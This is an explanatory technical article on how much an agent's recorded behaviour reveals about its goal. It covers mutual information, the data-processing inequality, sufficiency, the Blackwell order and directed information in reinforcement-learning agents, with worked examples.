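# How much an agent's behaviour reveals about its goal: data-processing inequalities and the measurement of goal-directed control

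## What does it mean for behaviour to carry information about a goal?

Goal information is the mutual information between an agent's goal and some record of its behaviour. It is the average amount, in bits, by which seeing the record reduces an observer's uncertainty about which goal the agent was pursuing. The idea combines information theory with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from rewards. Shannon founded information theory in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) to analyse telephone and telegraph systems. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, implies that a summary of a record never contains more goal information than the record itself.

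Researchers study goal information mostly because they are interested in control. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, start from the informal idea that an agent is in control if it can steer events in line with its intentions. If so, changing the agent's intentions should change what happens. A driver with a working steering wheel ends up in different places depending on where she wants to go, but if the steering column is cut, the car goes the same way whatever she wants. Goal information measures this kind of dependence. Empowerment, an older measure, is the most information an agent's actions could carry to future states, and its definition does not include a goal.

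If the future depends on an agent's goal, the agent may be in control, but this is still a hypothesis that needs testing in theory and in data. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) defines the same quantity but calls it revelation instead of control, because the formula does not measure whether the agent achieved its goal.

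### The agent, its goal and the observer

An agent is in a room with a left door and a right door. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, for example that the agent is in the room or beyond the left door. At each step the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves from state s to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The agent cannot change these transition probabilities, which belong to the environment and reflect conditions such as a slippery floor or a jammed door.

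An agent's goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), gives the probability of each action given the current state and the goal. More general policies may also depend on the time or the history so far. Once the start state, the policy and the transition probabilities are fixed, each goal g determines a probability distribution over what happens in the episode.

Before each episode starts, a goal G is drawn at random from a known distribution, the goal prior p(g), and it stays fixed until the episode ends. The agent knows the goal, but the observer does not. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assign the prior to whoever would infer the goal. It can express that person's ignorance about one agent, or the actual frequency of goals over a population of episodes, where such a frequency exists. Modirshanechi and colleagues let every state be a possible goal and make all of them equally likely, because they want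 to grade an agent on general competence rather than on a particular task.

The observer records a variable X, which may be the agent's final location, its whole path, or a single feature of that path. In their proofs, Modirshanechi and colleagues treat this as a communication problem in which the goal is a message, the policy and the environment together form a noisy channel, and the observer receives X. The mathematics applies even if the agent does not intend to communicate.

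### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures the observer's uncertainty before the episode:

H(G) = Σ p(g) log₂ (1/p(g)),

with the sum running over all goals. The logarithm to base 2 makes the unit the bit, a word Shannon took from the statistician John Tukey. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, explain the number through the game of twenty questions. Suppose there are four possible goals with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The best plan is to ask first about the likeliest goal, then about the next, and so on. It takes one question half the time, two questions a quarter of the time and three otherwise, 1.75 on average, and the entropy is also 1.75 bits. The match is exact because each question splits the remaining probability in half. In general the smallest average number of yes-or-no questions lies between H and H + 1. Entropy is zero when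 one goal is certain, and for N goals it is largest, at log₂ N bits, when all are equally likely.

Conditional entropy, H(G | X), is the uncertainty about G that remains after the observer has seen X. For each possible value x, the observer updates the prior to a posterior p(g | x) and computes its entropy. H(G | X) is the average of these entropies, weighted by the probability of each x. A single observation can still leave the observer less certain than before. In an example equivalent to one from Polyanskiy and Wu, a lamp lights up if at least one of two fair coins lands heads. Before the observer sees either coin, the uncertainty about the lamp is about 0.81 bits. It rises to 1 bit if the first coin turns out to be tails and drops to zero if it is heads. These outcomes are equally likely, so seeing the first coin reduces the uncertainty to 0.5 bits on average.

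Mutual information is the average reduction:

I(G; X) = H(G) − H(G | X).

An equivalent formula compares the joint distribution of goal and record with what it would be if the two were independent: I(G; X) = Σ p(g, x) log₂ [p(g, x) / (p(g) p(x))]. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare credit this form to Robert Fano and state that it is symmetric in G and X, never negative, and zero exactly when the two are independent.

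Back to the room. Let the two goals, "left" and "right", be equally likely, and let the agent leave through the door it wants 90% of the time and through the other door 10% of the time. Before the episode the observer has 1 bit of uncertainty. After seeing the agent leave by the left door, the observer puts 90% on "left" and 10% on "right", and the entropy of that posterior is

0.9 log₂ (1/0.9) + 0.1 log₂ (1/0.1) ≈ 0.469 bits.

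The right door gives the same figure by symmetry, so the goal information is 1 − 0.469 ≈ 0.531 bits. An agent that picks the intended door nine times in ten therefore provides only a little over half the information a perfect agent would, so goal information is not proportional to reliability.

Goal information, I(G; X), lies between zero and H(G). If a policy ignores its goal, the distribution over episodes is the same for every g, so the goal and the record are independent and goal information is zero for any record the observer might keep. Goal information can also be zero when an agent tries hard to behave differently for different goals, either because both doors are jammed or because the observer noted only the time of day. The upper limit is H(G) because H(G | X) cannot be negative. With two equally likely goals, this limit is 1 bit, regardless of the size of the building or the detail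 in the record.

The number also depends on the prior. If "left" is three times as likely as "right", the same agent with the same 90% reliability yields about 0.41 bits instead of 0.53, because the observer was less uncertain about the goal to begin with. Comparing two agents therefore means little unless both figures use the same prior.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues stress that goal information belongs to the whole collection of behaviours, one for each goal, rather than to any one episode. An agent that always takes the intended door scores the full 1 bit, but nobody could compute that figure from a single walk through a door without knowing what the agent would have done with the other goal.

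### The data-processing inequality

Observers rarely keep everything. They write down a summary Y of a fuller record X, and the data-processing inequality concerns what happens to goal information when they do. It needs one assumption, that G, X and Y form a Markov chain, written G → X → Y. This means that their joint distribution factors as

p(g, x, y) = p(g) p(x | g) p(y | x).

The last factor contains no g because Y is produced from X alone, perhaps with some added randomness. The summary Y and the goal are therefore independent given X. Xie's *Lecture 4*, from a Duke University course on information theory, highlights the case where Y is a fixed function of X, in which the goal, X and Y always form a Markov chain. For instance, the final state of an episode is a function of the sequence of states, so it cannot carry more information about the goal than the sequence does.

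The proof, which Polyanskiy and Wu give in a few lines, asks how much an observer would learn from X and Y together and works out the answer in two orders. It uses conditional mutual information, I(G; Y | X) = H(G | X) − H(G | X, Y), which is what Y adds on average for someone who already has X. Reading X first and Y second gives

I(G; X, Y) = I(G; X) + I(G; Y | X).

Reading Y first and X second gives

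I(G; X, Y) = I(G; Y) + I(G; X | Y).

Both lines are bookkeeping. The left side is H(G) − H(G | X, Y), and each right side splits that drop in uncertainty at a different halfway point. The Markov chain enters only now: since Y and G are independent given X, the term I(G; Y | X) is zero. Setting the two expressions equal leaves

I(G; X) − I(G; Y) = I(G; X | Y).

The right side is an average of mutual informations, none of which can be negative, so I(G; Y) ≤ I(G; X), which is the data-processing inequality. The equation above is more useful than the inequality because it gives the exact loss, which is the average information about the goal that the full record would still add for someone who has already read the summary. The argument does not depend on how the agent chooses, how the environment works or which prior is used.

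A summary of behaviour can carry more information about the goal than the behaviour itself if the summary has a second source of information about the goal. Suppose an assistant who knows the agent's instructions watches the room and writes "meant to go left" or "meant to go right". The note carries 1 bit of information about the goal, while the door the agent takes carries 0.531 bits. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which would limit the note only if it were based on the door alone. In practice, it is easy to add a second source by mistake, for example by including a label such as "succeeded" in the data, because someone had to know the goal to write that label.

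Random copying errors, however, do fit the chain. If a clerk notes the door correctly 90% of the time, the note agrees with the goal in 82% of episodes and carries about 0.32 bits about the goal, roughly 0.21 bits less than the door itself. Polyanskiy and Wu also give a stronger inequality for this kind of noise. A step that flips a two-valued record 10% of the time passes on at most 64% of the information the record held, whatever that information was about and however it got there.

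### When a summary loses nothing

Equality holds exactly when I(G; X | Y) = 0, that is, when the full record X adds no information about the goal G once the summary Y is known. Statisticians call such a Y a sufficient statistic of X for G. The observer's posterior over goals is then the same whether it is computed from X or from Y.

The textbook case is a biased coin. To estimate the bias from a series of independent tosses, the number of heads is enough and their order is irrelevant. The same thing happens if the agent passes through three rooms in one episode, each with a left and a right door, and picks the side it wants with 90% reliability each time, independently of the other rooms. With two equally likely goals the figures are:

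| What the observer keeps | Goal information (bits) | Error rate of the best guess |
|---|---|---|
| All three doors, in order | 0.862 | 2.8% |
| Number of left doors | 0.862 | 2.8% |
| The side chosen more often | 0.816 | 2.8% |
| The first door only | 0.531 | 10% |

The count of left doors is sufficient because, for a given count, every order is equally likely under either goal. The majority side is not sufficient, because it merges three left doors out of three, which make "left" about 99.9% likely, with two out of three, which make it 90% likely. The best guess is the same in both cases, so merging them does not change the error rate. A record can therefore lose information without making guesses worse, because mutual information also depends on how confident the observer should be.

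Goal information always depends on a prior over goals, but statistical sufficiency does not. Polyanskiy and Wu connect the two with the result that a summary Y is sufficient if and only if the data-processing inequality holds with equality under every prior. Equality under a single prior does not establish sufficiency. If that prior gives some goal zero probability, a summary can discard everything that distinguishes that goal and still preserve all the goal information calculated under that prior.

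The word "sufficient" can also be confusing, because it can mean enough to identify something or enough to act well on it. *Observations Meet Actions* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies agents facing a hidden variable that stays fixed for an episode, such as an unknown load on a robot, and a program that compresses the agent's experience into a short code. The chain runs from hidden variable to experience to code, and the condition above applies with the hidden variable in place of the goal. A code that meets it preserves everything the experience reveals about the variable, which the paper calls observation sufficiency. A code has control sufficiency if an agent that sees only the code can earn as much reward as one that knows the hidden variable. If two loads call for the same movements, a code that doesn't distinguish them loses information about the load without reducing the robot's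 reward.

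## Which records of behaviour can hold more goal information, and which cannot be ranked?

The same episode can leave very different records. Someone watching a robot in a building might keep its position at the end, every position it passed through, or every position together with every motor command. Modirshanechi and colleagues rank the usual choices in a short result, Corollary C.2. For a fixed policy, start state and goal prior,

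I(G; S_K) ≤ I(G; S_1:K) ≤ I(G; τ_K),

I(G; F^K,γ) ≤ I(G; S_1:K) ≤ I(G; τ_K).

The final state, S_K, is the state after K steps. The state sequence, S_1:K, lists all states from step 1 to step K, and the full trajectory, τ_K, adds the action the agent took at each step. The first-visit vector, F^K,γ, has one entry for every state in the environment. If the agent first reaches a state at step t ≤ K, the entry is γ^(t−1), where the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. Otherwise, the entry is zero. With γ = 0.9, a state that the agent first reaches at step 1 has the entry 1, and a state that it first reaches at step 3 has the entry 0.81.

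Papers differ in what they mean by "trajectory". Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mean the states without the actions, so the quantity they call goal revelation is the middle one in these inequalities.

### Why the ranking holds

Each record in the corollary is a function of the record to its right. Deleting the actions from the full trajectory leaves the state sequence. Deleting everything but the last entry of the state sequence leaves the final state, and noting when each state first appears in it gives the first-visit vector. None of these operations uses the goal, so both

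G → τ_K → S_1:K → S_K and G → τ_K → S_1:K → F^K,γ

are Markov chains, and the data-processing inequality applies at every arrow after the first. The proof makes no assumption about the environment, which can be as noisy as it likes, and the policy may depend on the time or on the whole history.

The exact form of the inequality also gives the size of each loss:

| Step down | What the observer gives up | Goal information lost |
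|---|---|---|
| Full trajectory to state sequence | The actions | I(G; A_0:K−1 \| S_1:K) |
| State sequence to final state | The earlier states | I(G; S_1:K−1 \| S_K) |
| State sequence to first-visit vector | Where the agent was whenever it was not entering a new state | I(G; S_1:K \| F^K,γ) |

Leaving out the actions loses no information about the goal if an observer can work them out from the states, as in a deterministic environment where different actions always lead to different next states. In a noisy environment, leaving them out can lose information. Suppose again that an agent leaves by its intended door 90% of the time. If the agent always heads for the right door and a slippery floor causes all the errors, its action carries the full 1 bit about the goal, while the door it leaves by carries 0.531 bits. If the floor is dry and the agent itself picks the wrong door 10% of the time,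 the action and the door each carry 0.531 bits. The state sequence has the same distribution in both cases, so an observer needs the record of actions to tell whether the floor or the agent causes the errors.

Observers can see an agent's actions in some settings but not in others. In *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to reveal its goal to a second agent or to hide it. They defined one measure for observers who see states and actions and another for observers who see only states. As an example of an action that observers may not see, they give the torque a robot applies to its joints.

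Reducing the state sequence to the first-visit vector loses the same amount of goal information for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, because an observer can read the time of each first visit off the entries. A vector with γ = 0.5 therefore holds exactly as much goal information as one with γ = 0.99. For these values of γ, the vector can lose information only if the agent returns to a state or stays in one, since otherwise the first-visit times give the whole path. At γ = 1 all entries are 0 or 1, and the vector shows which states the agent visited but not in what order. At γ = 0 only the state at step 1 has a non-zero entry.

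### Eight goals, three bits

A deterministic example shows how the levels differ. An agent starts in a hall and takes two steps. Its goal is an instruction with three parts, each set by a fair coin flip, so there are eight equally likely goals and H(G) is 3 bits. The first part decides whether the agent enters the west room or the east room at step 1. The second part alone decides whether it then goes to the north room or the south room, both of which it can reach from either first room. The third part decides whether it opens the last door with its left arm or its right arm, which have the same effect.

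| Record | Goals still possible afterwards | Goal information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | 4 | 1 |
| State sequence | 2 | 2 |
| First-visit vector, 0 < γ < 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Full trajectory | 1 | 3 |

An observer who finds the agent in the north room knows only the second part of the instruction. Also knowing the room at step 1 reveals the first part, and seeing the arm reveals the third. Each step down the ranking therefore loses 1 bit. The first-visit vector matches the state sequence because the agent never enters the same room twice.

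The example also shows that final states at different times have no fixed order. The agent consults its goal again at step 2, so G → S_1 → S_2 is not a Markov chain, and information about the goal need not fade between the room at step 1 and the final room. Here the final room reveals the whole second part of the instruction, about which the room at step 1 gives no information.

### The final state and the first-visit vector

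Corollary C.2 shows that the final state and the first-visit vector each hold no more goal information than the state sequence, but it gives no inequality between the two. Two small cases show that no such inequality holds in general. Suppose a building has a left room L, a right room R and a central room C, and there are two equally likely goals.

In the first case, K is 3, and the agent follows the path L, R, L for one goal and L, R, R for the other. Either way it first enters L at step 1 and R at step 2, so the first-visit vector is the same for both goals and holds 0 bits about the goal. The final state differs between the goals, so it holds 1 bit.

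In the second case K is 2, and the path is either L then C or R then C. The final state is always C, so it holds 0 bits about the goal. The first-visit vector has a non-zero entry for L under one goal and for R under the other, so it holds 1 bit.

The state sequence holds 1 bit in both cases, as the corollary requires. An observer who must choose between the two smaller records cannot tell which holds more goal information without knowing something about the policy. This choice arises in practice because the final state suits a task of being at the goal at exactly step K, while the first-visit vector suits a task of reaching it by step K.

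### A state read at a random time

Another common record is the discounted future state, S_γ,+. The agent runs indefinitely, and the record contains only its state at a random time T, chosen independently of the goal. T equals t with probability (1 − γ)γ^(t−1), so earlier steps are more likely, and the average T is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 steps for γ = 0.9. Modirshanechi and colleagues use this record alongside the others but leave it out of Corollary C.2.

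The discounted future state is drawn at a random time from the infinite state sequence, so it cannot hold more goal information than that sequence. It can, however, hold more than a finite sequence. Suppose an agent walks down a corridor for three steps whatever its goal, then at step 4 turns into the left or right room, depending on its goal, and stays there. If the two goals are equally likely, the first three states, S_1:3, hold 0 bits of goal information. With γ = 0.9, the random time falls after step 3 with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, in which case the state identifies the goal. The discounted future state therefore holds 0.729 bits.

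A second bound comes from imagining that the observer is also told the time T. Extra information cannot hurt, and T by itself carries nothing about the goal, so

I(G; S_γ,+) ≤ I(G; S_γ,+, T) = Σ (1 − γ)γ^(t−1) I(G; S_t),

where the sum runs over t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The right side is the discounted average of the goal information in the individual states. Equality holds when the time would add nothing for someone who already has the state, as in the corridor example.

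An observer who doesn't know the time can lose almost all the information about the goal. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms forever, in the order L, R, L, R for one goal and R, L, R, L for the other. The state at any known time identifies the goal, so every I(G; S_t) is 1 bit, and so is their average. Without the time, the observer finds the agent in L with probability 1/(1 + γ) under the first goal and γ/(1 + γ) under the second. For γ = 0.9 these are 52.6% and 47.4%, and the discounted future state holds about 0.002 bits. The state measure of Strouse and colleagues can also miss this difference, because they estimate it from visit counts pooled over all the steps of an episode. Over an even number of steps, both patterns give equal counts for the two rooms, so the measure is zero.

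The average also shows how long a finite recording must be before it does nearly bound the discounted future state. No state up to step K holds more than S_1:K does, and no later state holds more than H(G), so

I(G; S_γ,+) ≤ (1 − γ^K) I(G; S_1:K) + γ^K H(G).

With 50 steps and γ = 0.9, the last term is about half a percent of H(G), which an observer can usually neglect. With γ = 0.99 it is about 60%, so the recording is far too short.

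### What a richer record is good for

Mutual information is only one way to score a record. An observer might instead care how often her best guess is right, or about a decision in which some mistakes are worse than others. A theory from statistics gives the conditions under which one record is better than another for all such purposes.

The theory speaks of experiments. An experiment is a set of probability distributions over outcomes, one for each hypothesis. Here the hypotheses are the goals, the outcomes are the possible values of the record, and the distributions are p(x | g). A record Y is a garbling of X if some rule λ, which gives the probability of each y for each x, satisfies

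p(y | g) = Σ λ(y | x) p(x | g) for every goal g,

with the sum running over x. As *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) stresses, a single rule has to serve every hypothesis, so λ may not depend on the goal. All the steps down in Corollary C.2 are garblings of the simplest kind, in which λ is a deterministic function.

If Y is a garbling of X, someone who has X never has a reason to prefer Y, because she can garble X herself and then do whatever she would have done with Y. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, give this argument and note that the converse is much harder to prove. The converse is that if X does at least as well as Y for every prior and every payoff, then Y must be a garbling of X. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved the easy direction in general and the converse for two hypotheses, but left open whether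 the converse held for more than two. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited Sherman and Stein with the proof for experiments with finitely many outcomes and removed that restriction. The resulting ranking is called the Blackwell order.

Blackwell's theorem shows that the ranking of records applies to performance on tasks as well as to bits of information. An observer with the full trajectory can do at least as well as one with only the state sequence at any task that depends on the goal, whether the task is to bet on the goal, prepare to help the agent or try to block it.

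The Blackwell order also applies to other measures of information. If Y is a garbling of X, the observer's posterior after seeing Y is an average of the posteriors she could have had after seeing X, so X spreads her posteriors at least as widely around the prior. Any convex function of the posterior therefore has at least as large an average under X as under Y. Blackwell records a theorem by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman that one experiment is more informative than another exactly when every continuous convex function of the posterior has at least as large an average under the first as under the second.

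Negative entropy is one such function, and it gives mutual information. Another is the largest posterior probability, which gives the success rate of the best guess. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) proves that α-mutual information, a family of measures that generalises Shannon's, also respects the order. So do measures that replace the logarithm with an f-divergence, a distance between distributions defined by a convex function. Corollary C.2 still holds if any of these replaces mutual information, although the gaps will differ in size and some may vanish.

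The order can rank records when neither is a summary of the other. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms and, in each, independently picks the door on the side it wants with 90% reliability. The first choice is not a function of the second, but the two have the same distribution under each goal, so each is a garbling of the other and an observer should be indifferent between them. Seeing both choices is more informative than seeing either alone. This is consistent with a property that *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) requires of any sensible ranking, that seeing X and Y must be at least as informative as seeing X.

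### When neither record is a garbling of the other

For the paths L, R, L and L, R, R, the first-visit vector is constant and therefore a garbling of the final state. For L, C and R, C it is the other way round. A policy with more goals can combine the two so that neither record is a garbling of the other. Take four goals and three steps, with the paths

L, R, L; L, R, R; R, L, L; R, L, R.

The first-visit vector, with γ strictly between 0 and 1, shows only which room the agent entered first, and the final state shows only which room it ended in. If the four goals are equally likely, each record holds 1 bit of information about the goal.

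The tie depends on the prior. Suppose 90% of goals require starting in L, while the final room is still a fair coin flip independent of the first. The first-visit vector then holds 0.469 bits, because the observer could already guess most of what it shows, while the final state still holds 1 bit. If instead the first room is the coin flip and 90% of goals require ending in L, the figures swap. The policy and the environment are the same in both cases, so the ranking of these two records depends on the prior as well as on the agent.

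The order can also depend on the measure while the prior stays fixed. Let there be two equally likely goals, L and R, and four steps. In half of the episodes the agent enters its goal room first and then shuttles to the other room and back. In the other half it goes through C, L and R in that order, whatever its goal. At the last step it enters its goal room with probability 80% in either kind of episode. The first-visit vector identifies the goal with certainty half the time and is useless otherwise, while the final state is a moderately good clue every time:

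| Record | Goal information (bits) | Error rate of the best guess |
|---|---|---|
| First-visit vector | 0.500 | 25% |
| Final state | 0.278 | 20% |

The first-visit vector holds more bits of information about the goal than the final state does, but guessing the goal from it leads to more errors. By Blackwell's theorem, this could not happen if the final state were a garbling of the first-visit vector.

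Rauh and colleagues construct a sharper case, adapted here to goals. An agent wants to stay at home, leave by the left exit or leave by the right, with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. A friend can wait at one exit and scores a point for meeting the agent there. She may look at one of two lights, and her best plan with either is to wait on the left if it is green and on the right if it is red. Light A is green two-thirds of the time when the agent wants to stay or go left, and never when it wants to go right. Light B is always green when the agent wants to stay, one-third of the time when it wants to go left, and never when it wants to go right.

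Light B carries about 0.66 bits of information about the goal and light A only 0.31, but the friend scores 1/2 on average with light A and 3/8 with light B. Much of the extra information in light B is about whether the agent's goal is to stay at home, in which case neither exit earns her anything. If she knew in advance that the agent was leaving, with left and right equally likely, light A would carry 0.46 bits and light B 0.19, and ranking the lights by bits would give the same order as ranking them by her score.

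One record can carry at least as much information about the goal as another under every prior and still be worse for some decision. Rauh and colleagues point to known examples of channels that compare this way, where the less informative channel is not a garbling of the other. By Blackwell's theorem, that channel is then better for some decision. A complete test is easier with only two goals. According to Blackwell, the comparison then depends only on the rates of two errors, mistaking the first goal for the second and mistaking the second for the first. The better record must allow at least as low a rate of one error at every rate of the other.

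Economists and statisticians have looked for ways to compare pairs that Blackwell's order leaves unranked. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls the order "quite demanding" and loosens the definition of a garbling so that more pairs become comparable. When the number of outcomes is finite, a linear programme can compute how far an unranked pair is from satisfying Blackwell's condition. Le Cam's deficiency, an older quantity, measures how far the best attempted garbling falls short. Neither method requires choosing a single prior or payoff, but both give a degree of approximation rather than a guarantee for every decision.

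### Conditions for a fair comparison

Corollary C.2 compares different records of the same behaviour, so it does not imply that one agent's full trajectory holds more goal information than another agent's final state. For example, a trained agent that always ends in its goal room can have 1 bit of goal information in its final state, while an untrained agent that ignores its goal has 0 bits in its full trajectory. Comparing such figures also requires the same goal prior for both.

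How much an observer can learn about the goal also depends on whether they know the start state. Suppose a switch starts up or down with equal probability, and the goal is either to flip it at the first step or to leave it alone. Someone who knows the starting position can infer the goal from the final position, which then holds 1 bit of information about the goal. Someone who doesn't know the starting position learns nothing about the goal from the whole sequence of later positions, because up and down are equally likely under both goals. Comparing the first observer's final position with the second observer's sequence would seem to break the corollary, but the inequality holds if both know the start or if neither does.

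Researchers often want to know the most goal information that any policy could produce in an environment. These maxima follow the same order as the values under a single policy. Let π* be a policy that maximises I(G; S_K). Under π*, the state sequence holds at least as much goal information as the final state, so the maximum of I(G; S_1:K) over all policies is at least as large as the maximum of I(G; S_K). The same argument applies to the other inequalities.

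The policies that attain these maxima can differ. Suppose an agent has four equally likely goals, and its environment has three separate paths to a north room but only one to a south room. To maximise the information in the state sequence, the agent must take a different path for each goal, which gives 2 bits. It then ends in the north room for three of the four goals, so the final state holds only 0.811 bits. To maximise the information in the final state, it must end in each room for two of the goals, which gives 1 bit. The two goals that end in the south room then share a path, so the state sequence holds at most 1.5 bits. No policy achieves both maxima, so training an agent to reveal its goal through its path may make its destination less informative than it could have been.

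### Choosing a record when the relevant feature is unknown

An observer often does not know which aspect of behaviour reflects the goal. Biologists have the same problem with cells, which respond to chemical signals for purposes the experimenter can only guess. Nemenman (2011), in *Information theory and adaptation*, recommends measuring the information between the whole signal and the whole response. If this information is small, the response also carries little information about any feature of the signal, including the one the organism needs. The experimenter can therefore bound the organism's performance without knowing what it is trying to compute.

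The same rule applies to goals. If the full trajectory holds 0.1 bits about the goal, then the final state, the first-visit vector and any other statistic computed from the trajectory can hold at most 0.1 bits. The trajectory also cannot hold more than 0.1 bits about any aspect of the goal, such as whether it lies in the north wing. To show that behaviour reveals little about the goal, researchers therefore need the richest available record, because the path or the actions could hold a great deal of information even if the final state holds little.

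The rule limits an average over goals, so a low value does not mean that every goal is hidden. Suppose there are 100 equally likely goals, and an agent behaves identically for 99 of them and differently for the last. The full trajectory holds only about 0.08 of a possible 6.64 bits of information about the goal, yet an observer can recognise the last goal whenever the agent pursues it. If that goal is the one that matters, she should measure how much the trajectory reveals about whether the agent is pursuing it, and compare the result with the maximum for that question, which is also about 0.08 bits.

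The richest record can hold a lot of information about the goal while a particular feature of it holds none. Suppose an agent has eight equally likely goals and, for each one, presses a different button that is wired to nothing, then walks the same route every time. Its full trajectory would hold 3 bits of information about the goal, but its state sequence would hold none. An actual observer may also be unable to extract the information in a record. Strouse and colleagues treat their measures as upper bounds on what the second agent can infer, since that agent may lack the computing power to decode what it sees. Nemenman cautions against treating the total information as the thing to maximise. The bacterium *E. coli* swims towards nutrients, but the concentration around the cell differs from the rate at which the cell can consume the nutrient, and the bacterium does not necessarily maximise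 information about the concentration.

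## Where do the agent's actions fit in, given that it reacts to what it sees?

An agent's goal can affect the world only through the agent's actions. If the agent fixes all its actions in advance, then G → actions → states is a Markov chain, and by the data-processing inequality the states carry no more information about the goal than they do about the actions. If the agent looks at each state before it acts again, the actions also depend on the states, and the Markov property can fail.

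Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a short counterexample. The states are pure noise that the agent can't influence, and its only action is to report whether the first state matched its goal. The goal and the first state are independent coin flips, so the states alone carry no information about the goal. But someone who also knows the action can work out the goal from the first state, so I(G; states | action) is 1 bit. It would be zero if the goal, action and states formed a Markov chain in that order.

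The inequality still holds in that example, because the states hold no goal information. It fails for an agent that controls a lamp with a switch. The lamp is on or off at random at step 1, and the agent is equally likely to want it on or off. The agent presses the switch only if the lamp doesn't already match its goal. The final state of the lamp always matches the goal, so it holds 1 bit of goal information. The action holds 0 bits about the final state, because the agent presses the switch half the time whether the lamp ends up on or off.

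### Directed information

James Massey introduced a quantity in 1990 that handles feedback. Directed information from actions to states is

I(A_0:K−1 → S_1:K) = Σ I(A_0:t−1; S_t | S_1:t−1),

with the sum running over t = 1 to K. Each term is the information that the actions so far give about the next state, for someone who already knows the past states. For the lamp it is 1 bit: if you know that the lamp was off, hearing that the agent pressed the switch tells you that it is now on.

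Ordinary mutual information between actions and observations also counts the agent's reactions. Suppose it rains half the time and an agent opens an umbrella exactly when it is raining. The umbrella and the weather share 1 bit of mutual information, but the directed information from umbrella to weather is zero. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues restate a conservation law, proved by Massey and Massey in 2005, that the mutual information between actions and observations equals the directed information from actions to observations plus the directed information from earlier observations to actions. Abel and colleagues call an agent's capacity to be influenced by its observations its plasticity. They prove that the sum of plasticity and empowerment cannot exceed a limit set by the available actions and observations and the time interval, so an agent at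 the limit can gain one only by losing some of the other.

Derpich, Silva and Østergaard (2013), in *Fundamental Inequalities and Identities Involving Mutual and Directed Informations in Closed-Loop Systems*, point out that Massey assumed actions affect the state immediately and the agent reacts after a delay. If the effect is delayed and the reaction is immediate, the formula can pair an action with the state that prompted it. An agent that merely copies each state would then appear to cause all of them. To avoid this, they leave out actions that came too late to affect the state in question. The definition above does the same, since A_t−1 is the last action before S_t.

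### Massey's inequality, step by step

Massey's argument, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply to goals, establishes that

I(G; S_1:K) ≤ I(A_0:K−1 → S_1:K) ≤ closed-loop empowerment.

Closed-loop empowerment is the largest directed information that any policy could produce, where each action may depend on everything that has happened so far.

The proof begins with a single step and asks how much the goal and the actions together reveal about S_t, for someone who knows the earlier states. Taking the actions first and the goal second gives

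I(A_0:t−1; S_t | S_1:t−1) + I(G; S_t | A_0:t−1, S_1:t−1).

The term with the goal is zero, because the environment's transition probabilities depend on the current state and action but not on the goal. Taking the goal first and the actions second gives

I(G; S_t | S_1:t−1) + I(A_0:t−1; S_t | G, S_1:t−1).

The two totals are equal. Adding them up over all steps turns the first total into the directed information. In the second total, the terms with the goal add up to I(G; S_1:K), and the rest add up to the directed information for someone who already knows the goal. So

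I(A_0:K−1 → S_1:K) = I(G; S_1:K) + I(A_0:K−1 → S_1:K | G).

The last term can't be negative, which proves the left-hand inequality. The right-hand one holds because an outsider who doesn't know the goal can still describe how the agent picks its actions, and this description is one of the rules over which closed-loop empowerment takes its maximum. The agent's directed information therefore cannot exceed that maximum. The outsider's description may need memory even if the agent has none, because past actions are evidence about the goal and therefore about the next action.

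### What lies in the gaps

The gap at the left-hand inequality, I(A_0:K−1 → S_1:K | G), is the influence on the states that comes from randomness in the agent's behaviour rather than from its goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call it goal-blind influence. It is zero if the policy is deterministic, because the goal and the past states then determine every action. The gap at the right-hand inequality is the influence that the agent could have had but didn't.

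The room with two doors and two equally likely goals shows both gaps. All figures are in bits.

| Agent and floor | Goal information in the door | Directed information | Closed-loop empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent always heads for its goal, floor diverts it 10% of the time | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Agent picks the wrong door 10% of the time, floor is dry | 0.531 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent flips a coin, floor is dry | 0 | 1 | 1 |
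| Agent always goes left, floor is dry | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Directed information is a poor measure of purposeful control because it can be too high or too low. The agent that flips a coin has as much directed information as any agent could have, but none of it depends on the goal. A deterministic agent that only ever has one goal has zero directed information, however much its actions matter, because past states fully determine those actions.

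In randomly generated environments, the gaps were small. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drew 50,000 one-step situations with five outcomes and eight actions, and had the agent always take the action most likely to bring about its goal. Goal information averaged 0.497 bits, which was 85% of the average closed-loop empowerment of 0.585 bits. Because the agent was deterministic, the whole difference was unused influence. The set-up favoured a close match, because every outcome was a possible goal and the environments contained nothing irrelevant for the agent to control.

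### Feedback loops in general

Derpich and colleagues prove results for a much wider class of systems, in which several components pass signals round a loop and outside signals such as noise enter at each one. The components can be non-linear, random and changing over time. The only requirements are that no component depends on future signals and that a signal takes at least one step to travel round the loop.

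Their main theorem concerns the directed information from one signal in the loop to another. It equals the mutual information between the receiving signal and all the outside signals that enter elsewhere in the loop, as long as these are independent of the noise that enters between the two signals. For an agent, the outside signals are its goal G and whatever private randomness R it uses to choose its actions, while the environment's noise enters between the actions and the states. The theorem then gives

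I(A_0:K−1 → S_1:K) = I(G, R; S_1:K) = I(G; S_1:K) + I(R; S_1:K | G).

This recovers Massey's inequality. The goal-blind influence is then the information that the states give about the agent's private coin flips to someone who already knows the goal.

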